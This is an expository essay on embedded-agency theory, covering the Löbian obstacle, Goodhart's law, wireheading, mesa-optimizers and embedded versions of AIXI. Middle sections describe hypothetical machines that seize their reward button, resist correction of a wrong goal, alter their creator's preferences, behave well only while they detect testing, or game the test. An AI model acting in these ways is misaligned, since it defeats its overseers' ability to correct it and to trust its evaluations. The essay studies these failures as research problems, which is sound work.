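Standard decision theory can't represent an agent that trusts its successor to act rationally without knowing which actions it will take. The theory assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, so an agent that knows its successor will act rationally also knows what the successor will do. Researchers have therefore studied agents that reason about their successors by formal proof. MIRI thinks real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but regards proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

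### The Löbian obstacle

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent with a safe default action for every observation and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent does not fully trust this component, so each suggestion must come with a proof, in a formal theory T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion if the proof is valid.

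Suppose a program of this kind controls a dam's floodgate, and the component suggests installing a faster version with the same design and defaults. To approve it, the program would have to reason as follows.

1. From the new version's code, it proves that the new version will depart from a default only after finding a proof in T that the departure is at least as good.
2. To conclude that the departure really will be at least as good, it needs the principle "if T proves P, then P" for every such claim P.
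3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a claim only if T also proves the claim itself.
4. The program can't predict which departures the new version will make, so it needs the principle for all of them. T would then have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which is false for any sensible default.

The program therefore rejects the new version, although both apply the same standard to their actions. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The program's designers trusted the original design because they believed that whatever T proves is true, but the program can't use that argument to trust its successor.

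Adding the principle to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. If P is "0 = 1", the axiom implies that T never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so the program could approve opening the floodgate at any time.

Approving a successor is harder than approving a single action. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that a builder who delegates has to endorse every judgement the successor might make. The paper suggests reducing the successor to an assistant that proves theorems but never acts. The builder can then check each proof before acting on it, but gives up a successor that can work alone.

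The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. According to Fallenstein and Soares, such a machine can't approve another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. The problem also extends beyond programs that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. Many models in game theory and philosophy rely on these logics, and the paper proposes replacements.

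### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor causes a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Waiting therefore seems safe at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

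The Löbian obstacle keeps an agent that uses ordinary set theory from making this mistake. The agent can't prove that its next self's reasoning is sound, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button by default. Any way around the obstacle must still prevent this mistake.

The paradox depends on the agent not caring when the button is pressed. If a press at the next step were worth only 0.9 times as much as a press now, the argument would guarantee only that lower value, and the agent would press the button at once.

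### What the partial solutions give up

The simplest solution is a stack of theories. T₀ is ordinary set theory, and each higher theory adds the axiom that whatever the theory below it proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't approve another successor. Leaving its code unchanged doesn't help, because the agent would then have to use T₇ to approve a future self that also uses T₇, which it can't do.

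Fallenstein and Soares find another approach more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can prove that the next one is right about statements of the form "for every time t, some condition holds up to t", where a computer can check each case. One example is "for every time t, the agent has not destroyed the world up to t". An agent can then justify an endless series of rewrites. But it can't accept "someone will press the button eventually" just because its successor has proved it, since that statement does not have this form.

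This approach can handle goals that add up rewards over time, if later rewards count for less. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of successive steps are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. All the rewards after the tenth step can then add at most 1/1,024 to the total. The agent can express a comparison between two plans as a series of claims about finite stretches of time, each with a known limit on how much later rewards can add.

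A third approach relies on stronger assumptions. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built the principle "if P is provable, then P" into a computer program that checks proofs. To do so, they assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite number so big that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists. With an infinite hierarchy of such numbers, they could also implement a technique called model polymorphism. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* says this technique avoids both the obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but that there is still a problem with how an agent can trust itself when it treats itself as part of nature.

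Logical inductors, which price unproved sentences like shares in a market, give up certainty. One might expect self-trust to mean only that an agent's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows why this is too weak. Suppose an agent gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 and is sure that tomorrow it will become certain of the wrong answer. Tomorrow's expected probability is also 0.5, but the agent plainly doesn't trust its future self. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something stronger, which is roughly

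P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If a logical inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above 0.95, it gives φ at least 0.95 now.

This can't hold exactly. The sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5" is a counterexample. If the agent learns that the future probability will be exactly 0.5, it knows that the sentence is false, so its present probability should be 0. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent learns its future probabilities only with slight imprecision. If it learns that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

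A logical inductor also comes to trust formal theories from experience. It becomes confident that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to any length one can compute, but it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. These results hold only in the long run and concern the inductor's own later beliefs, not a successor of a different design. Because a logical inductor doesn't choose actions, it can't decide whether to install a new version of itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also doesn't require certainty, only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

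An agent may correctly prove something about its successor's code, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that any proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's memory is reliable. An agent that might be damaged can't remove this dependence by reasoning more carefully.

Some engineers still hope to use proofs for self-modification. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a system makes to itself should carry a proof that chosen properties of the system will survive. This could avoid the Löbian obstacle if the part that checks the proofs never has to approve its own replacement. *Darwin Godel Machine* describes a coding system that improves by repeatedly modifying itself. The evidence for its progress is benchmark results instead of proofs, and a benchmark score is only a proxy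 for what the system's users want.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. Suppose Emmy wants a large tomato crop and builds a machine to grow it. Because the crop is months away, she tells the machine to favour tall plants.

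**Regressional.** A plant's height is imperfect evidence of its crop. Convert height into a score in the same units as the crop, with 0 as the average:

score = true value + error

Suppose that value and error are independent, with mean zero and the same distribution. By symmetry, each accounts for half of a score on average, so a plant that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. Equal variances alone would not be enough, because if the true value could only be +1 or −1, its expected value could not be 1.5. The gap between the best plant's score and its true value tends to grow with the number of plants compared. If value and error are both normal with variance 1, the best-scoring of ten plants has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1, while the best-scoring of a thousand averages about 4.6 and 2.3.

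Halving every score removes the disappointment but doesn't change which plant comes out on top. A correction can change the choice if some measurements are better than others. For normal distributions,

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If a second plant scores only 2 but its error has a quarter of the variance, its expected value is 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so it is the better choice. The choice can also change when every measurement is equally noisy. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true value is normal with variance 1, and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, while a score of −8 means a true value of 2, so the plant with the lower score is better. These corrections require realistic probabilities for value and error, which an agent smaller than its world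 may not have.

In the **extremal** case, taller plants may well bear more fruit within the ordinary range of heights, but with enough fertiliser the machine can grow enormous leafy plants with hardly any tomatoes. Observing only ordinary plants would not reveal this.

One remedy is *quantilization*, which limits how hard the agent optimizes. The agent starts from a range of trusted actions and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f. If the score is off by at most c on average over the whole range, the agent overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 when the agent chooses from the top tenth and 1 when it chooses from the top hundredth. Someone still has to supply the trusted range and the value of c. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to build a successor that also quantilizes.

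In the **causal** case, the machine puts the pots on blocks. The plants now measure taller from the floor, but this doesn't improve the crop. Height tracked the crop only because healthy plants grow taller and produce more.

In the **adversarial** case, nurseries learn that the machine buys the tallest seedlings, so they deliberately make height a worse proxy by keeping seedlings in the dark to make them stretch. Agents that exploit the proxy can also arise inside the system, because a large enough search may turn up a program that games the test.

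### Taking over the reward

Emmy might instead reward the machine by pressing a button when she is pleased. A capable machine can then get more reward by seizing the button than by growing tomatoes. Researchers call this *wireheading*. The machine still has an incentive to do this if the button is inside it.

Demski and Garrabrant favour a proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent uses its present standard to judge the outcomes it predicts, instead of predicting how much reward it will receive. With invented numbers:

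| Plan | Reward the machine would receive | Value by its present standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grow tomatoes | 10 | 10 |
| Seize the button | 100 | 0 |

A machine that maximises future reward seizes the button, while one that judges outcomes by its present goal grows tomatoes. The second machine would also refuse a change to its code that gave it a different goal, because it would judge that change by its present goal too. This is useful if the goal is right, but if Emmy got it wrong, the machine has a motive to stop her from correcting it.

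Emmy may also be unable to write her standard down, so the machine has to learn it from her. The machine might then try to change what she wants. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it, which would make them very easy to satisfy.

### Goals that a search brings in

Even if Emmy states her goal perfectly, she may not know how to design a machine that achieves it. She can instead search through millions of programs and keep the one that grows the most tomatoes in a test greenhouse. The winner may itself be an optimizer, which Demski and Garrabrant call a *mesa-optimizer*, and its goal may differ from hers. It might aim to gather red, round objects. In the greenhouse, only ripe tomatoes fit that description, so it scores perfectly. Outdoors, it might gather red rubber balls instead.

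They expect such differences because the program has to simplify the problem to solve it, and so tends to pursue an easier goal that usually correlates with the original one. Their main example is evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. This example shows that such differences can arise, but not how often, and they acknowledge that one may doubt whether evolution is an optimizer.

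More testing may not expose the problem. A program meant to grow tomatoes could do so while it detects that it is being tested, then pursue its own goal when the test ends. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with programs that should only print 1. A program that prints 1 forever is hardly shorter than one that prints 1 a trillion trillion times and then prints 0. To be sure from its output alone that a program will only print 1, one would have to watch it for a time that grows faster than any computable function of its length. Reading the code would settle this simple case, but programs produced by machine learning are often hard to read.

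Deliberately designed parts can also conflict. Suppose one part of an agent forms beliefs and another chooses actions that score well according to those beliefs. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, deceiving the first part may become the easiest way to score well. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design should not depend on its parts staying equally powerful.

### Which of these problems would Alexei have?

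Alexei, outside his video game, never has to approve his own future self. AIXI likewise assumes that its future self will maximise expected utility. Either could build a helper in its environment, but with unlimited reasoning it could work out everything the helper would do. A Cartesian agent with limited time would face the Löbian obstacle if it had to rely on a helper's proofs without checking them. Emmy faces the obstacle even if she builds nothing, because she has to rely on her future self.

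Goodhart's law doesn't require embeddedness. A statistician who selects plants from a spreadsheet will be disappointed by the top scorer, and suppliers can game the spreadsheet. Wireheading doesn't require embeddedness either, if the reward comes from outside. Demski and Garrabrant's example of an agent that would seize its reward button is AIXI. But Emmy, their embedded agent, can change her own goals, whereas AIXI can't rewrite the rule that makes it want reward.

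A Cartesian agent like Alexei may also find a program with a different goal from his own when he searches for one to play his game. That program can lose him the game, but it can't alter his mind. Emmy's search runs on the same physical parts as the rest of her thinking, so a program she finds may be able to alter her memory or her goals.

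## Can the theory of universal agents be rebuilt with the agent inside the world?

Marcus Hutter's definition of AIXI, the formal counterpart of Alexei, is only two lines long, so it is easy to see where it places the agent outside the world. Several researchers have since tried to rewrite the definition with the agent inside.

### AIXI's formula

At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Let m be the last step. In a form close to the one that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use, AIXI's action at step t is

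argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

where

ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that answer a_1…a_m with e_1…e_m

Each program p is a hypothesis about the environment. It reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. A program of L bits has weight 2^(−L), so simple environments count for more, and a program no longer counts once its output contradicts what the agent has seen. The bracket adds up the future rewards. The alternating sums and maxima make up a plan. Each sum covers the percepts that might come next, and each maximum gives the value of the best action the agent can then take.

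Suppose the agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, that its only percept is a reward of 0 or 1, and that there are just three programs:

| Program | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| Pay 1 for button 1 and 0 for button 0 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Pay 1 for button 0 and 0 for button 1 | 4 bits | 1/16 |

The agent presses button 1 first, because the second program has twice the weight of the third. If it gets a reward, only the second program remains, and the agent keeps pressing 1. If it gets nothing, it tries button 0.

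The double bar in ξ marks the boundary between agent and world. The agent sends actions to the world and receives percepts from it, and nothing else passes between them.

The later maxima contain a second assumption, that AIXI will still choose the best action at step m whatever the environment has done in the meantime. A program can represent a world where all rewards stop, but not one where somebody rewires AIXI to press the wrong button. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that overlooks such changes to its memory or hardware may take great risks.

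The third assumption concerns computing power. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can identify them all, so nobody can calculate ξ exactly. One can only approach it from below, by running more programs for longer and adding the weights of those that print the right percepts. AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approach in this way. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute, because it has to compare two values when either may still rise, so its hypotheses don't include AIXI itself. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI can't consider itself part of its environment or consider an environment that contains another AIXI.

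### Letting the world compute the agent

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory into the environment, while a separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At every step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines what that version will actually be. In this setting, no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

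They then remove the separate device, so that the environment also runs the agent. Let π_t be the agent's entire state at step t, including its program and memory. Its value is

V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) · [γ_t · u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π_t, u is the utility of the history so far, and the weights γ make later steps count for less. The optimal agent is the initial program π_1 with the highest value among programs of at most l bits. Without the limit l, the best program might be infinitely long. In practice, l is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write.

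This formula contains no actions, percepts or maximum. The only choice is that of π_1, before anything happens, and from then on the agent does whatever the world computes. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, and add that the programmers are also part of the world.

Their example uses the Game of Life. With l = 10,000, the agent could start as any pattern in a square of 100 by 100 cells. It has a "heart", a small pattern that gliders from outside can destroy, and its utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives. Suppose the heart survives each step with probability 0.9 in one starting pattern and 0.99 in another. If the steps after the start have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the two patterns have values of 0.82 and 0.98. The agent may later drift out of the square, and the boundary between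 the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear.

Orseau and Ring think survival may require the agent to learn and react intelligently, but a very simple pattern might be enough. In the Game of Life, small patterns called eaters can destroy an arriving glider and then regain their shape. If every glider came along the same path, an eater in the right place would protect the heart indefinitely. The definition ranks starting patterns by their results, so the best one need not contain anything like an agent.

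The account also has no theorem about how well the optimal agent learns. It depends entirely on ρ, which its inventors admit they understand poorly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that the framework gives no way to calculate ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

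MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls the framework a better fit for the real world than the usual one, but warns that agents in it may have the problems of self-reference that lead to the procrastination paradox. Orseau and Ring avoid these problems by judging each program on what happens when the world runs it. The best program reasons about itself only as far as doing so helps. This is enough for someone who can compare all the programs from outside the world, but the programmers are inside it and would have to estimate the programs' values with computers much smaller than the world.

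### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

A different line of work keeps AIXI's channels and tries to give the agent hypotheses that include agents as powerful as itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduces the difficulty with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that know each other's code, each may try to predict the other by running it, and then neither ever finishes. More computing power doesn't help, because if both could predict correctly, the loser would have switched.

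An oracle, in computer science, is a hypothetical device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The question is whether program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, and the rules are:

- if the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1;
- if it is less than p, the oracle answers 0;
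- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The third rule prevents a contradiction. Let M be a program that queries the oracle about whether M will return 1 with probability greater than ½, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

1. If x is below ½, M returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes x equal to 1.
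2. If x is above ½, M returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, which makes x equal to 0.
3. If x is ½, M returns 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may answer at random, and x = ½ is consistent.

The oracle therefore has to answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. If M's query used a probability of 0.7 instead, the only consistent oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.3, and M would return 1 in 70% of runs.

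This is a fixed-point argument. A graph can show, for each x, which probabilities of answering 1 the rules would allow. It stays at 1 until x = ½, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. Because the graph has no gap, it must cross the diagonal, where the allowed probability equals x. If the oracle could only give definite answers, the graph would have no vertical section and would not cross the diagonal. When the argument covers all programs and thresholds at once, x becomes an infinite list of numbers. For this case, Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a crossing under similar conditions.

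An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anybody. Suppose action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent constructs a program that returns 1 with probability

(0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

and asks whether this is more than ½. It isn't, so the agent takes action 0. When two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and in Matching Pennies this makes both players toss fair coins.

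Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. If two drivers do equally well by both keeping left or both keeping right, one oracle makes them keep left and another makes them keep right. The oracle coordinates the drivers, so they do not work out for themselves which side to use.

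The theorem requires the laws of physics to run on the same oracle as the agents. It also requires a description of the world that marks the place of each agent's action, so that someone can replace the action and see what follows. Replacing an action this way is causal surgery, and Soares and Fallenstein described the difficulties it raises for embedded agents.

### How the oracle supplies a grain of truth

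So far the players know exactly what world they are in. Players who have to learn each other's strategies need beliefs that give the true strategies positive probability, a condition called a grain of truth. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. Finding a large class of strategies that satisfies the condition proved very hard.

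One can't simply add the missing strategies. Suppose player 1's best strategy is not on the list of strategies player 2 considers possible. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, which may change player 2's own best strategy. That new strategy may be missing from player 1's list, and adding it there may change player 1's best strategy.

Some small classes of strategies contain the best reply to any beliefs about their members. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some round and then defect, or defect forever as soon as anybody has defected.

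*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2016 solution that uses reflective oracles. Its class consists of all strategies that a program can compute with one such oracle. The class includes every ordinary computable strategy, best replies to beliefs about the class, and a mixture that gives every member a positive weight. A player can therefore hold open-minded beliefs about the others without leaving the class.

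Ordinary Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, provided they know the game. If they don't know it, they may never learn, because trying something new can look too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. For any computable game and any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best reply then approaches 1.

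The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that eventually become as good as one likes, although it can't determine when they have. This is an improvement on AIXI, which is limit-computable only if one settles for nearly optimal choices. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider reflective AIXI, the version with a reflective oracle, an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness. They think it is seriously limited, however, because it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would regard improving itself. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their account of why Nash equilibria arise is natural only if it is natural for all players to share one oracle.

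### One distribution for actions and percepts

A more direct way to put AIXI into its world is to use the same hypotheses to explain both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that print the whole history a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …, with shorter programs given more weight. To evaluate an action, the agent treats it as if it had just observed it and predicts the likely percepts that follow. Its own action is therefore evidence about which program is running, as in evidential decision theory.

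Joint AIXI can fail even in a very simple world, where the reward is always the number of the button the agent just pressed. In the three-program example, AIXI's second hypothesis describes this world. It starts with a weight of 1/8 and keeps it, so AIXI soon predicts correctly. Joint AIXI has no such hypothesis, because its programs must print the actions as well as the percepts, and the rule "each percept copies the action before it" doesn't specify the actions.

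Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of button presses, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero. The proof adapts a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor of bits. Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains that the 2011 construction uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the free bits so that the predictor stays uncertain about the copies. No computable sequence has this effect.

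The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, because a program may print a few symbols and then nothing more. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment, wherever the actions come from. Whether this also works for environments that involve chance is an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter draw only a limited conclusion from the failure, because they let an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce the harmful sequence. Nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. The underlying weakness is that joint AIXI's own choices lie outside its hypotheses, so the usual guarantee of learning doesn't apply to its history.

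Kusum shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle does not have this problem. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the copying rule for percepts and repeats the predictor's forecasts for actions. With the oracle, this hypothesis belongs to the predictor's class, so it has positive weight. The two make the same forecasts for actions, so the predictor can do worse than the hypothesis only on percepts, and the hypothesis's weight limits how much worse.

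The result also covers rules that involve chance, and rules that give only a range, like the infra-Bayesian hypothesis that a coin's probability of heads stays between 0.4 and 0.6. If K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than ε is at most

(K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²)

For K + C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3,500 forecasts in an endless sequence. But Kusum's predictor does not act, so the theorem doesn't show how well an agent would choose if it relied on these forecasts.

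### An agent that predicts its own behaviour

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine joint prediction with hypotheses, called universes, that can include the agent. Each universe gives probabilities for the agent's actions and percepts, and may contain other agents that are predicting this one. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs using both what it did and what it saw. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, given what its actions would indicate about the universe. Every possible history must have a positive probability, which avoids the 0/0 problem for actions the agent doesn't expect to take.

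The prisoner's dilemma shows how this changes a decision. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the agent considers four universes:

| Universe | Linked beliefs | Separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Only the other cooperates | 0.1 | 0.25 |

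With linked beliefs, the agent's own cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. With separate beliefs, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2, so it defects. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent of their kind behaves exactly like a Cartesian one if its beliefs about itself and its environment are separate.

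They also prove that a prior that favours short programs always links the two. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one agent and a copy takes little more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes where agents resemble one another.

Their main theorem about learning again requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's beliefs give the true universe a positive probability. Under this condition, the agent's predictions of both its percepts and its own actions converge to the true ones. To meet the condition, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses can include programs that use the predictor itself.

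The theorem leads to new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to other agents' choices. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best given how the choices are actually linked. All the results in the table hold approximately.

| Setting | Cartesian Bayesian agents reach | Embedded Bayesian agents reach |
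|---|---|---|
| Repeated games with visible moves and known rewards | Nash equilibrium | subjective embedded equilibrium, and embedded equilibrium under further conditions |
| General games with partial observation | subjective correlated equilibrium | subjective correlated embedded equilibrium |

These results show that agents can cooperate, not that they will. Two agents that see no link between their choices can settle on defecting. An agent can also cooperate because of a false belief. Suppose its partner always cooperates, but the agent believes that the partner would defect if the agent did. The agent cooperates and gets 2 every time, as it predicted. It never defects, so it never finds out that defecting would have brought 3. The convergence theorem covers only histories that occur, and no such history contradicts this belief.

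### Is an agent that models itself fully embedded?

The accounts change different parts of AIXI:

| Account | Computability | Prior | Fixed channels? | Can the world alter the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | limit-computable only if nearly optimal choices suffice | environments, simpler ones first | yes | no |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | the agent has only the computing power its world provides | ρ, which nobody knows how to specify | no | yes, completely |
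| Reflective AIXI | limit-computable | environments that may use the oracle | yes | no |
| Joint AIXI | harder to compute than its own hypotheses | whole histories, simpler ones first | yes | no |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | needs a reflective oracle or inductor | universes that may contain the agent | yes | it can predict this, but its full planner ignores it |

*From AGI to ASI* says the framework of Meulemans and colleagues addresses AIXI's failure to account for both other agents like itself and its own place in the world. The framework does account for other agents, but the last entry in the table is relevant to whether it accounts for the agent's own place in the world.

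Suppose a robot runs for ten steps and starts by pressing one of two buttons. The red button gives a reward of 1 but burns out a circuit, and the robot then makes a worthless choice at each of the remaining nine steps. The green button gives no reward and does no damage. At each later step, a good choice gives a reward of 1. The robot will therefore get a total reward of 1 if it presses red and 9 if it presses green.

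Suppose the robot's model of itself predicts all this correctly. Meulemans and colleagues define a best response in which the agent replaces its predicted actions with the policy that would earn the most. The robot therefore values red at 1 + 9 = 10 and green at 9, and presses red. It correctly predicts what it will do with a burnt circuit but, like AIXI, mistakenly plans as if it could do something else.

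Meulemans and colleagues also define a one-step planner, which optimises only the next action and relies on its self-model for the rest. This planner values red at 1 and green at 9, so it presses green. The self-model protects the robot here because the robot plans only one action ahead. They prove that, under further conditions, such planners come to act like full planners, but this result is for agents that always carry out their planned action.

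Even the one-step planner can't represent every kind of damage. It updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule on the true history of its actions and percepts, so the formula can't describe a fault that changes its memory of that history or the way it updates.

Each of the full planners also has a Cartesian counterpart. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an ordinary agent will behave identically to the embedded agent if it is given the embedded agent's predictions about percepts as a single fixed environment. They reply that the two agents still have different beliefs, which matters if an agent explores by picking a hypothesis at random. The agent is therefore embedded in its beliefs, but its channels and planning are still set up as in AIXI.

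The agent is not smaller than its world either. It can model universes that contain equally powerful agents because they all share the same oracle or inductor. No pattern in the Game of Life could serve as a reflective oracle, since the grid performs only ordinary computations. An agent made of the grid's cells could at best approximate one, using space and time that it would also need to protect its heart.
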